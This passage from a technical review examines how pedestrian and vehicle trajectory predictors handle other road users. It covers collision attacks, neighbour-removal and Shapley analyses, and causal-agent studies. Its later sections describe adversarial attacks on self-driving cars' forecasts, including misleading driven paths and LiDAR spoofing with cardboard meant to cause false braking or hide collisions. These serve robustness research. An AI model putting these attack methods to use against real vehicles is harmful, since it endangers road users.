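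Some of these failures are easy to excuse. In an encounter at the third step, two people walking towards each other at normal speed are about 3.2 metres apart and will meet in 1.2 seconds. Real pedestrians would usually have begun to turn by then, so a past in which both walk straight ahead is unusual. The researchers also say that a late change of course is difficult, and they leave out the first two steps for this reason. The collision rate didn't fall steadily with time, though later encounters should be easier to avoid. Both networks had trouble in the middle of the horizon, when there was still time to step aside. The researchers suspect a bias in the data or in the networks' structure.

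This is the best evidence for the third premise because it shows the predictors failing at the behaviour in question, in a simple scene.

### The frozen-neighbour test

Another of their tests counts against the strong reading, on which the predictors take no account of other people. S-ATTack shrinks the distance d between the forecasts for the target agent (Ŷ¹) and a neighbour (Ŷʲ). If u is the unit vector pointing from the neighbour's forecast position to the target agent's, the distance changes with the perturbation R as follows:

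∂d/∂R = u · (∂Ŷ¹/∂R − ∂Ŷʲ/∂R)

The first term in the brackets is the shift in the target agent's own forecast, and the second is the neighbour's reaction to it. In the frozen-neighbour test, the attacker sets the second term to zero, which treats the neighbours' forecasts as fixed during the search. If a predictor forecast each person in isolation, that term would already be zero, so the test would not weaken the attack.

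The attack failed in the scene that Saadatnejad and colleagues show, although the ordinary attack had produced a collision there. When the predictor was given the altered path, it moved the neighbours' predicted paths out of the way. In another scene they show, Social-Attention and directional pooling also adjusted their forecasts to avoid a collision, while Social-LSTM hardly changed its forecasts.

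The researchers conclude from the frozen-neighbour test that the models have "limited social understanding", enough to counteract some perturbations. In their closing section, they write more bluntly of a "lack of social understanding". The milder wording fits the evidence better, though the test is only one example, with no count of how often the frozen attack fails. It also has broader support, since Kothari and colleagues found that the better interaction modules roughly halve the number of collisions between forecasts. A model can also react to the wrong neighbour, which Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) investigate in *Super Agents and Confounders* by removing neighbours from the scene.

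### Forecasts that need not fit together

Two forecasts can collide even when each is as good as possible. Suppose Ann and Ben meet head-on in a corridor. They both step 0.4 metres to their own left half the time and to their own right the other half, so they always pass 0.8 metres apart.

A marginal predictor that has learned this perfectly assigns a probability of one half to each person's two options. If a researcher samples Ann's path and Ben's path independently, the two collide half the time. If the predictor must instead output a single path and training penalises the squared error, the best forecast for each person is the average of left and right, which is straight ahead, so the forecasts always collide. In both cases the model has learned each person's behaviour correctly, but its output cannot express that their choices depend on each other.

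This objection applies only partly to the six attacked predictors. The four on Trajnet++ forecast one step at a time, and each step uses everyone's forecast positions so far. *Social NCE* describes this as fully joint prediction. Such a network can adjust its forecast paths to avoid an approaching collision. It could still average left and right in an exactly symmetrical encounter, but such encounters are rare. Social-GAN goes further because, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes, it uses one random input for everyone in the scene, which lets their futures vary together. It still forecast collisions in 85% of cases under attack. The objection fits Social-STGCNN better because its later forecast steps do not account for where the neighbours have moved.

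Some models output many possible futures, called samples. If Ann's path in one sample overlaps Ben's path in another, the model has not predicted a collision, because the two paths belong to different futures. Weng and colleagues compare paths only within a sample, and the predictors they tested still had average collision rates of 5% to 11%.

Research on vehicles suggests that marginal prediction adds to the overlaps. *Scene Transformer* (2021) compares joint and marginal versions of one architecture and finds that the joint version's forecasts overlap less, although they have higher marginal error.

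Joint forecasts can also be wrong without any collision. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) tested four predictors on encounters between vehicles whose paths cross. It found cases of mode collapse, in which the forecasts leave out some possible outcomes, such as the other car passing first.

### Worst case and average

The third premise also confuses how often a model fails with whether a failure exists close to a given scene. Directional pooling's 88% collision rate under attack measures only how often the attack finds a failure nearby. A model could have this rate and still avoid collisions most of the time, if almost every scene has a small set of failures close to it. Directional pooling's collision rates are much lower on unaltered input and under random noise, which suggests that this is roughly the situation. The model has learned to avoid collisions in typical scenes, though less reliably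 than people do, but it does not avoid them across the full range of inputs an attacker can search.

Strong sensitivity to the input also doesn't imply a lack of avoidance. Kothari and colleagues simulated crowds with ORCA, which has collision avoidance built in, and found scenes in which noise of up to a centimetre sent the walkers along very different paths. They removed these scenes from their data because nobody could expect a network to predict them.

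Saadatnejad and colleagues did not include a control attack on a network without an interaction module. Such a network has no social awareness by design. If S-ATTack produced about as many collisions there as with directional pooling, the collision rate under attack would be a poor measure of how much a predictor has learned about other people. The rate might even be lower without the module, because the neighbours' forecasts cannot react to the target agent, so the attacker can steer only the target's predicted path.

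A low collision rate can also mislead. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests models that generate video of what happens next on the road, using 100 recordings of real collisions. It measures recall, the share of these collisions that the model reproduces. When a generated video contains no collision, human reviewers note why. Sometimes the other road user brakes or swerves, but in other videos the other road user fades out of the picture or the scene freezes. If collisions were only counted, all of these videos would be scored as avoidance.

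### No built-in avoidance, or too little data?

Saadatnejad and colleagues offer two explanations for the collisions, the lack of a built-in bias towards avoidance and the shortage of training data, but leave testing them to future work. The two are connected, since the researchers expect a built-in bias to matter less as the amount of data grows.

Kothari and colleagues found support for the data explanation in experiments on simulated crowds. They trained networks on 54,513 scenes in which four to six ORCA walkers start on a circle and head for the opposite side. The forecasts collided in 19.0% of cases without an interaction module and in 0.6% with the best module. On real recordings, the same module's collision rate was 6.8%. A network can therefore learn avoidance almost completely without having it built in. However, the simulated task was easier because every walker followed the same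 rule and the networks received the direction of each walker's goal.

Real data are more limited. The ETH, UCY and WildTrack recordings in Trajnet++'s training split provide about 12,800 scenes. In about 3,800 of them the main pedestrian meets someone head-on, and nearly nine in ten of those come from two recordings. Adding more recordings like these may not help much, because paths that collide are extremely rare in such data, as *SafeCritic* points out. The network therefore sees almost no examples of the collisions that people were avoiding.

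The case for building collision avoidance into a predictor rests on tests with crowds unlike the training data. *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023) compares two learned predictors that contain social-force terms with two that do not, Y-net and S-CSR. All four produce few collisions on test scenes similar to the training data, but the two with social-force terms do better when people are packed closer together. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) redesigns Social-GAN and reports about 40% fewer collisions and about 10% less error on Trajnet++ than three competing predictors. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the design and training.

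The training objective is a third possible explanation. The researchers don't list it as a hypothesis, but they do recommend training on more social measures. Kothari and colleagues changed only which errors were penalised in training. They stopped penalising errors for bystanders, who often stand still or walk straight, and kept the penalty for the main pedestrian, who is usually interacting with someone. The collision rate fell from 7.4% to 5.4% on real data and from 11.9% to 2.2% on simulated data. Weng and colleagues added a joint error term to AgentFormer's training and lowered its collision rate from 6.3% to 5.4%.

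*Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* penalises imminent collisions directly. Its training loss for Social-LSTM is

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ f(τₜ)

The first sum is the squared distance between the recorded and forecast positions. In the second, τ is the time until the person would touch the nearest potential collider if both kept their current velocity. The function f is close to 1 when τ is short and close to 0 when it is long. With a suitable weight λ, the number of collisions halved in sparse scenes without any increase in average error, and fell by 20% in dense scenes.

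All of these results concern unaltered inputs, and predictors rank differently under S-ATTack than they do without an attack. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to attack each version of a network using that version's own gradients. If the collision rate under attack fell steadily as the same network trained on more recordings, lack of data would be the better explanation. If the rate stayed high until the researcher added a repulsion term, the missing bias would be the better explanation. A version that differed only in its loss would test the third explanation. It would also help to compare adding ordinary recordings with adding the same number of simulated near misses, because a network may need examples of particular situations more than a larger dataset.

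## Do predictors pay attention to the right neighbours?

Predictors respond somewhat to the right neighbours, at least on driving data, but they also respond to many that should make no difference. On the commonly used pedestrian recordings, several well-known predictors are about as accurate without neighbours as with them. The experiments behind these findings leave the observed paths unchanged and either remove neighbours from the scene or score how much each one contributes to the forecast. They don't search for damaging inputs, so they describe a predictor's ordinary behaviour better than attacks do. Their weakness is that no recording shows what would have happened without a given neighbour.

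### Shapley values

The simplest test is to remove one neighbour and see how much worse the forecast gets. It fails when two neighbours have the same effect. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians who block a car's path. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still in the way, so the test would suggest that neither matters.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid this problem by dividing the credit for a forecast among all the neighbours. Let E(S) be the forecast error when the predictor receives only the neighbours in group S, and let n be the total number of neighbours. The Shapley value of neighbour i is

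φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S) − E(S and i)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the reduction in error when i joins the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that φᵢ is the average reduction over all the orders in which the neighbours could join. A positive φᵢ means the neighbour makes the forecast more accurate.

Suppose a predictor forecasts a car that has a cyclist in front of it and a parked van nearby. These errors are invented:

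| Neighbours the predictor receives | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| Cyclist | 1.2 m |
| Van | 2.2 m |
| Cyclist and van | 1.6 m |

The error falls by 0.8 metres if the cyclist joins first and by 0.6 metres if the cyclist joins after the van, so the cyclist's Shapley value is the average, 0.7 metres. The van raises the error by 0.2 metres when it joins first and by 0.4 metres when it joins second, so its value is −0.3 metres. The two values add up to 0.4 metres, the difference between the error with no neighbours and the error with both. The forecast would be more accurate with only the cyclist.

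The method also splits credit between the two pedestrians who block the road. If the error is 2 metres with neither of them and 1 metre with either or both, each gets half a metre of credit. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because 20 neighbours form more than a million groups. A common shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders in which neighbours can be added.

### The road user's own past

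*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applied Shapley values to Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN. It scored the road user's own past by comparing it with standing still, and each neighbour by comparing the scene with and without that neighbour. Its "social interaction score" is the score of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, averaged over a dataset. It used only one neighbour per scene because usually only a few have any influence.

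On ETH/UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the road user's own past contributed by far the most, and the social interaction score was close to zero. The researchers also added a random road user from another scene or another time, who contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours.

Removing all the neighbours at once gave the same result. The table shows the average displacement error of the best forecast, first with neighbours and then without. Units differ, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. Trajectron++Edge is the researchers' variant of Trajectron++, which treats each neighbour separately instead of merging all neighbours of one type.

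| Predictor | ETH/UCY | Stanford Drone | nuScenes | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

The data from professional basketball games are the exception. Removing the other players and the ball raised the error by 23–57%, and real players contributed clearly more than random ones. These networks can therefore learn interactions when the recordings contain enough of them, which supports the view that the usual pedestrian data are part of the problem.

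Makansi and colleagues conclude that on the common benchmarks the predictors are "unable to reason about interactions", but their scores don't establish this. They point out that a small Shapley value can mean either that the predictor missed a neighbour's influence or that there was none to find. In these recordings, many people walk beside a companion, whose past movement adds little information for predicting theirs beyond their own past movement.

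Displacement error is also a poor way to detect avoidance. A sidestep of 0.4 metres can prevent a collision but hardly change an error averaged over thousands of mostly uneventful walks. However, in Kothari and colleagues' tests on scenes where people interact, interaction modules reduced both the error and the number of collisions between predicted paths.

The result still helps interpret S-ATTack, which targeted PECNet and Social-STGCNN on the same datasets. If these two predictors hardly use their neighbours on those datasets, most of the collisions probably came from the attack steering the target agent's own forecast. That might help explain why the two predictors had the lowest collision rates under attack, although the difference in data could also explain it.

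### Human labels of who matters

Forecast error can't show whether a predictor relies on the neighbours that really influenced the driver. Roelofs and colleagues therefore had five labellers watch 20-second clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car's position. The researchers counted a road user as a causal agent if even one labeller marked it, to be sure that the rest were irrelevant.

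On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. The causal ones were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. The five labellers did not always agree, and about a quarter of the causal road users were marked by only one of them.

The researchers then removed neighbours and forecast the path of the recording car. For each scene they took the change in the error of the best of six forecasts, ignored its sign and averaged the result:

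average change = (1/n) Σ |error after removal − error before removal|

Here n is the number of scenes. The table gives the results in metres for three predictors trained to forecast only the recording car's trajectory. For the last column, the researchers removed only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones.

| Predictor | Error in the full scene | Change, causal agents removed | Change, non-causal agents removed | Change, equal number of non-causal agents removed |
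|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.062 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.042 |

Removing all the non-causal agents changed the error by 26% to 38% of its original value, almost as much as removing the causal ones. This figure counts both increases and decreases in error. The forecasts improved in many scenes and got worse in slightly more, so the average error rose by only 3% to 6%. Even when the researchers removed the causal agents, MultiPath++'s forecast moved closer to the recorded path in 42.7% of scenes.

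The comparison with equal numbers is more favourable to the predictors. Removing a causal agent changed the error 2.5 to 3 times as much as removing a non-causal one. Distance could explain part of this difference, because causal agents are closer, and a predictor that gave more weight to anyone nearby would also pass this test. A fairer control would match the removed agents for distance as well as number.

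Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why irrelevant road users matter to the predictors:

- The predictors may use parked cars to infer where the road is, although they also receive a map. After the removal, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road.
- Nearly empty scenes may be too rare in the training data for the predictors to handle them well.
- The predictors may have memorised chance patterns. When the researchers trained MultiPath++ for too long, one of its forecasts slowed down for no reason after they had emptied the road.

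Training on more data reduced the problem. One version of MultiPath++ had a relative change of 37.0% when trained on a tenth of the recordings and 25.1% when trained on all of them. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training lowered the figure to 22.3% and reduced the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. Joint prediction did not help. The joint version of Scene Transformer had a relative change of 34.5%, compared with 26.6% for the marginal version, which was also trained to forecast everyone. The researchers suspect that forecasting everyone together makes the network attend more to irrelevant road users.

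Some of the sensitivity may also be correct. The labellers did not have to consider chains of influence, so for the last driver in a queue of five cars, they would mark only the car directly in front. The first car counts as non-causal, yet if it brakes, the last driver will soon have to brake too. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and adds that neighbours who are irrelevant individually may matter as a group. In its simulations, people often changed course when more than two such neighbours were removed together. When that happens, the recorded path is no longer the right answer, and it is reasonable for a predictor to change its forecast.

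Recent papers build on the labels. *ControlledShifts* (2026) holds out the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents as a test set and masks those agents. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) checks how road users that are causal to the ego vehicle behave in simulated traffic.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues combined Shapley values with the human labels and tested more recent predictors. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on a fifth of the Waymo data. They trained each of these five times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting point, so the five copies of a predictor differ only by chance. They also trained BeTop, a joint predictor, three times on the full Waymo data.

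They scored each neighbour by its effect on the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the predictor gave a low probability to the path the road user actually took. They call a neighbour a "Super Agent" if including it lowers this value and a "Confounding Agent" if including it raises it. Then they added the neighbours back one by one, starting with the most helpful. QEANet's negative log-likelihood fell with the first few neighbours and then rose again, giving a U-shaped curve.

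The table gives the best forecast's average displacement error, in metres. The two datasets use different forecast horizons, so their errors are not comparable.

| Predictor | Data | All neighbours | Only helpful neighbours | No neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
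| BeTop (joint) | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

For QEANet, the helpful neighbours alone lower the error by 0.211 metres, but all the neighbours together lower it by only 0.114 metres, because the harmful ones cancel almost half of the benefit. By contrast, Makansi and colleagues found that neighbours made no difference on the same dataset.

Results on the Waymo data are much better. Neighbours reduce MTR's error by 22%, and filtering out the harmful ones would reduce it by less than one per cent more. Jost and colleagues' general claim that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out therefore fits QEANet but not MTR or EDA. Waymo's dataset is much larger than nuScenes, which may partly explain the difference. Harmful neighbours also hurt QEANet's predictions much less on its training scenes than on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised irrelevant details.

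Both ends of the comparison need some caution. The researchers identified the helpful neighbours from the path the road user actually took, which a predictor in traffic cannot know. Even if neighbours moved the forecast at random, some would move it towards the recorded path, and keeping only those would reduce the error. So a better-designed QEANet might not be able to reach 1.106 metres. The predictors tested without neighbours had trained with them, so some of the increase in error may come from the unfamiliar empty scene. A predictor trained without neighbours might do better than 0.893 metres.

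The five copies of QEANet also differed in which neighbours improved their forecasts. For each neighbour, Jost and colleagues calculated the share of copies whose forecast it improved, so a share of 0 or 1 means that all five gave the same result. If each neighbour had helped or harmed each copy at random, with equal odds, all five results would match for about one neighbour in sixteen. The real distribution was close to this random baseline. When the researchers instead ran a single copy five times with different random samples, the results were mostly consistent, so the differences between copies come from training.

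This is the most worrying result in the study. If the copies had learned how traffic works, they should have learned to rely on roughly the same neighbours. However, the measure counts only whether a neighbour helps or harms, not by how much. A distant parked car that barely changes the score counts as much as a car about to pull out. The copies could therefore disagree about hundreds of unimportant neighbours and still agree about the few that matter. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its effect would show whether they agree about those few.

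The evidence from human labels is mixed. Across five copies of MTR, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and non-causal agents followed the random baseline. But in a test that used the method of Roelofs and colleagues, removing the causal agents changed MTR's error by 62%, and removing the non-causal ones changed it by 13%. For EDA the figures were 73% and 17%. Since there are far more non-causal agents, the difference per neighbour is even larger.

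These results are compatible. Causal agents strongly affect MTR's forecast but don't reliably move it towards the recorded path. A predictor may respond to the car ahead and still incorrectly forecast how the driver behind it will react. The removal results show that MTR doesn't treat all road users alike. They don't show that its response to causal agents is right, because nobody knows how the driver would have behaved without them.

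### Filtering out irrelevant neighbours

If predictors respond to too many neighbours, an obvious remedy is to limit how much they can learn from them. Jost and colleagues did this with a conditional information bottleneck, an extra module that compresses the information about neighbours before the rest of the network receives it. Let B be the information about the neighbours, C its compressed version, X the road user's own past and Z its actual future. In principle, the module minimises

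L = −I(Z; C | X) + β I(B; C | X)

I(Z; C | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information C adds about Z beyond the information X provides. The first term rewards the module for keeping information that helps with the forecast. The second penalises it for keeping any information about the neighbours, and β sets the size of this penalty. The module therefore learns to keep a detail about the neighbours only if it improves the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty, and this training doesn't require labels for the causal agents.

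The benefits of the bottleneck were modest. On the full set of test scenes, the error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR, from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, and from 1.203 to 1.191 for QEANet. It rose from 1.604 to 1.627 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. The bottleneck did make the nuScenes predictors less sensitive to random noise in the observed positions. At the lower of two noise levels, LAformer's error changed by 0.35% with the bottleneck and 1.06% without it.

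For MTR, removing non-causal agents now changed the error by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, and removing causal agents changed it by 58.1% instead of 61.7%. Jost and colleagues count both reductions as greater robustness. That makes sense for non-causal agents, but a predictor should respond when a causal agent disappears, so a smaller response there could also mean that it gives less weight to the road users that matter. The copies still differed in which neighbours helped, and the researchers accept that the bottleneck does not train a predictor to distinguish causal agents from the rest.

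*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) tries to make that distinction explicit. Its predictor, CRiTIC, has a separate network that estimates which road users influence which others and gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1. The main network multiplies its attention to a neighbour by this weight. During training, it also receives random noise in place of the information that the weight blocks, so relying on neighbours with low weights doesn't help it. A penalty keeps most of the weights low.

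Removing the non-causal agents changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9% when it kept 4% of the possible connections, and by 16.0% when it kept 20%. The error of MTR, on which CRiTIC's main network is based, changed by 21.5%. But CRiTIC forecast the recording car less accurately in the full scenes. Its errors were 0.389 and 0.362 metres, compared with 0.339 for MTR. On Waymo's general benchmark, the two models were almost equally accurate.

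Ahmadi and colleagues also point out that a predictor that ignored all its neighbours would get a perfect score on this test, because removing them could not change its forecast. Low sensitivity to non-causal agents is therefore a good sign only if the predictor still responds to the causal ones. CRiTIC's weights agreed with the human labels to some extent, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.37. A random ranking would score about 0.13, the share of road users that are causal, and a perfect one would score 1.

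Another method, CaDeT, separates features within the network instead of whole neighbours. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), CaDeT uses attention to pick out the relevant features, replaces the others with random samples based on other scenes, and penalises the network if its forecast changes.

### The same scene without one person

All these tests lack the counterfactual, meaning the path that the road user would have taken if a neighbour had been absent. In the real world nobody can run the same scene twice. Rahimi and colleagues got round this by simulating pedestrians with ORCA, the rule-based avoidance method. They ran a scene, removed one person and ran it again from the same starting positions and with the same goals. The causal effect of person i on the walker of interest is then

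cᵢ = average distance between the walker's path with i and the walker's path without i

A neighbour counts as non-causal if this distance is below 0.02 metres and as causal if it is above 0.1 metres. The simulated walkers could react only to people nearby and within a 210-degree field of view. This let the researchers separate direct influence from indirect influence, where someone the walker never sees changes the path of someone the walker does see.

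They trained six predictors on such scenes and removed neighbours from the input one at a time. For each neighbour, they compared the shift in the forecast with the true causal effect. The two differed on average by 0.02 to 0.05 metres for non-causal neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 metres for direct causal ones and 0.35 to 0.72 metres for indirect ones. AutoBot, which they examined more closely, usually underestimated the causal effects, especially the indirect ones.

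Rahimi and colleagues conclude that predictors' main weakness is responding too little to causal neighbours rather than too much to irrelevant ones, which reverses the emphasis of *Causal Agents*. The small gap for non-causal neighbours proves little by itself, since a predictor that ignored everyone would have no gap there. The large gaps for causal neighbours are better evidence, because they occur only when a predictor gets the response wrong. One limitation is that the predictors were forecasting an ORCA crowd, where people react to each other by a fixed rule.

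The researchers then used the simulated effects as training data. A predictor first turns a scene into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then produces the forecast from that. Let dᵢ be the distance between the representations of the scene with and without neighbour i, measured by the angle between them. If neighbour j has a larger causal effect than neighbour i, then removing j should change the representation more. The training loss penalises the network when it does not:

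L = max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ + m)

The small margin m requires dⱼ to be clearly larger than dᵢ. The network learns to rank neighbours on simulated scenes and to forecast paths on real ones. The hope is that what it learns about which neighbours matter will carry over to the real scenes, even though ORCA models the real recordings poorly, with an average error of 1.28 metres on ETH/UCY.

The table gives AutoBot's average displacement error on ETH/UCY, in metres. For the control in the middle column, the researchers simply added the simulated scenes to the ordinary training data.

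| Share of real training data | Real data only | With simulated scenes as ordinary data | With the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100% | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

With the ranking loss, AutoBot needed only a quarter of the real data to match the error it otherwise reached with all of it. The control shows that having more scenes does not alone explain this. A cruder version, which used only whether a neighbour was causal and not how strongly, helped less. The ranking loss also lowered the error from 0.562 to 0.544 metres on basketball data. With another predictor, Multi-Transmotion, it lowered the error from 0.379 to 0.342 metres on JRDB, a dataset for robots that move among people.

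The improvements in displacement error are consistent but small with the full data, at about 4% on ETH/UCY. The researchers could check causal effects only in simulation, so the real-world results do not directly show that the network now responds to the right people. They did not report collision rates on the real data or attack the retrained network.

### Attacks in empty traffic

Only one of these removal experiments includes an adversarial attack. Zhang and colleagues altered one vehicle's past to increase the error of its forecast, then repeated the attack after removing half or all of the other road users. They used the Apolloscape dataset of urban traffic and three predictors, GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++. The error under attack hardly depended on how many other road users were present. In a related test on GRIP++, the attacker had to forecast the surrounding traffic instead of knowing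 where it would be, and the attack still had 95% of its usual effect.

This fits the finding by Makansi and colleagues that a road user's own past dominates the forecast, so an attacker who controls that past has little need of the neighbours. Because an attack exploits the most sensitive part of the input, the same predictors may still use surrounding traffic in ordinary driving. The attack also targets only displacement error, and an empty scene has nobody to collide with, so the experiment cannot show how much the neighbours contribute to the collisions in S-ATTack. In the one scene Saadatnejad and colleagues used to illustrate their frozen-neighbour test, the attack's success depended on the neighbours' reactions.

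## How can one driver's path mislead a self-driving car's forecast?

A driver near a self-driving car can mislead its forecast by slightly changing speed and position without leaving the lane. When Zhang and colleagues computed such paths for three vehicle predictors, the average forecast error more than doubled. S-ATTack searches for forecasts in which two people collide, but most attacks on vehicle predictors are designed only to make the forecast wrong, sometimes in a direction that would make the self-driving car brake or fail to brake. These attacks show how easily a forecast can be changed, but few test whether the predictor has learned that drivers avoid each other.

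### The attacker at the wheel

In the usual threat model, the attacker drives the target agent, a car close to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's sensors track this car correctly, but the attacker has chosen its path to mislead the predictor.

In the attack Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a period in the near future, forecasts where the surrounding traffic will be, and computes a misleading path. The attacker then drives exactly along that path, for instance by letting software control their own car. The path must be physically possible, and it must look like normal driving so that the self-driving car doesn't treat it as an anomaly.

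Attackers who drive a path computed to mislead the forecast would put themselves in danger, as Zheng, Ying and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* adds that a driver could hardly follow such a path precisely, and that the computation assumes a particular speed for the ego vehicle. In its alternative attack, the attacker places pieces of cardboard around a parked car so that the ego vehicle's laser scanner misjudges the parked car's position. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car will pull out across the ego vehicle's planned path. On nuScenes, this attack reached a collision rate of up to 63%.

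### What each aim would make the planner do

An attacker's simplest aim is to increase the forecast's average or final displacement error (ADE or FDE), but a large error can be harmless. For example, if the predictor forecasts that a parked car will drive away from the ego vehicle, the error is large but the planner doesn't need to react.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added four directional aims, which push the forecast left, right, forwards or backwards. The attacker maximises

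D = (1/T) Σₜ (Yₜ − Zₜ) · rₜ

where Y is the forecast, Z is the recorded future and rₜ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, relative to the car's recorded direction of travel. A forecast position 3 metres ahead of the recorded one and 1 metre to its left adds 3 to the sum for the forward aim and 1 to the sum for the left aim.

Three of their example scenes show what a planner might do with such forecasts:

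- **False lane change.** The target agent drove alongside the ego vehicle. Shifts of up to half a metre raised the average leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the forecast crossed the ego vehicle's future path. By the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, the ego vehicle would brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake and could cause a rear-end collision.
- **Hidden lane change.** The target agent really was moving into the ego vehicle's lane. The attack pushed the forecast back to the right, and the ego vehicle would have detected the lane change 2.5 seconds late.
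- **False braking.** The target agent was about 10 metres ahead. The average backward error rose from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, so the ego vehicle would have slowed down for a car that was not braking.

The false lane change, which the researchers also reproduced with Apollo in a simulator, comes closest to testing social awareness. Drivers rarely swerve into a car alongside them, so a predictor that accounted for the ego vehicle's position should give this forecast a low probability. But some drivers do cut in, and Zhang and colleagues did not count how often the altered forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's path across all their test scenes.

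Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues propose a more dangerous aim, the "false negative collision attack", which hides a real collision. A false alarm causes unnecessary braking, but a missed collision may leave no time to brake at all. The attacker alters the target agent's future path as well as its past and minimises

L = minₜ ‖Z̃ₜ − Eₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ ‖Ỹₜ − Yₜ‖

Here Z̃ is the altered future, E is the ego vehicle's recorded path, Ỹ is the forecast from the altered past, and Y is the forecast from the original past. The first term steers the target agent into the ego vehicle, while the second keeps the forecast unchanged.

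They tested this on the same left turns as their false positive attack, at the point when the oncoming car could only just stop in time. In about 74% of scenes, the altered path ran into the oncoming car's recorded path, but only about 2% of the forecasts did. But this version of the attack moved the positions freely and required accelerations no car can produce.

### How Zhang and colleagues compute the path

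The attack uses projected gradient descent, starting from a random perturbation R. Besides the 1-metre limit on each shift, the altered path X¹ + R has to meet limits on speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. Each of these quantities must stay within μ ± 3σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the dataset. The check includes three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the path has no sudden jump where it joins the original one.

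If the path breaks a limit, the attacker shrinks the perturbation to θR, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which X¹ + θR meets every limit. The same θ scales every shift, so if one point has moved 1.25 metres, θ can be at most 0.8, and all the other shifts also shrink by at least a fifth, even if they broke no limit.

Limits taken from a dataset are loose if the dataset contains extreme values. The maximum acceleration along the direction of travel was 1.5 metres per second squared on NGSIM, a dataset of highway traffic, and 2.6 on nuScenes. On Apolloscape it was 9.9, which is about as hard as a car can brake in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on Apolloscape, so the attacker there had much more freedom than the phrase "normal driving" suggests.

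A single-frame attack targets one forecast. But the self-driving car makes a new forecast at every time step, so one bad forecast may not affect its driving for long. A multi-frame attack maximises the average error over P forecasts in a row. If each forecast uses H observed positions, the attacker alters H + P − 1 positions. On Apolloscape, H is 6 and there are two positions per second, so a three-second attack covers six forecasts and alters 11 positions. Multi-frame attacks are harder because the forecasts share most of their input, and a shift that spoils one forecast may improve the next.

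The black-box version, which uses particle swarm optimisation instead of the gradient, raised the error on Apolloscape about as much as the white-box version did. That isn't surprising, because six positions have only 12 coordinates to search, while an image has thousands of pixels. The white-box perturbations were smaller overall because the gradient helps to avoid unnecessary changes.

### Results on three predictors

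Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random scenes from each of the three datasets and attacked three prediction models published in 2019 or 2020: FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++. On average, the single-frame white-box attack increased the average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and the final displacement error (FDE) by 150%. The directional attacks moved the forecast by 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres lengthwise, and 62.2% of attacks shifted it by more than half a lane width (1.85 metres).

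That share seems to include shifts along the direction of travel, for which half a lane width is a weak threshold. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers that distance, 1.85 metres, in less than a fifth of a second.

The averages also hide large differences. The table gives the ADE in metres, first on the unaltered path and then under attack.

| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
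|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
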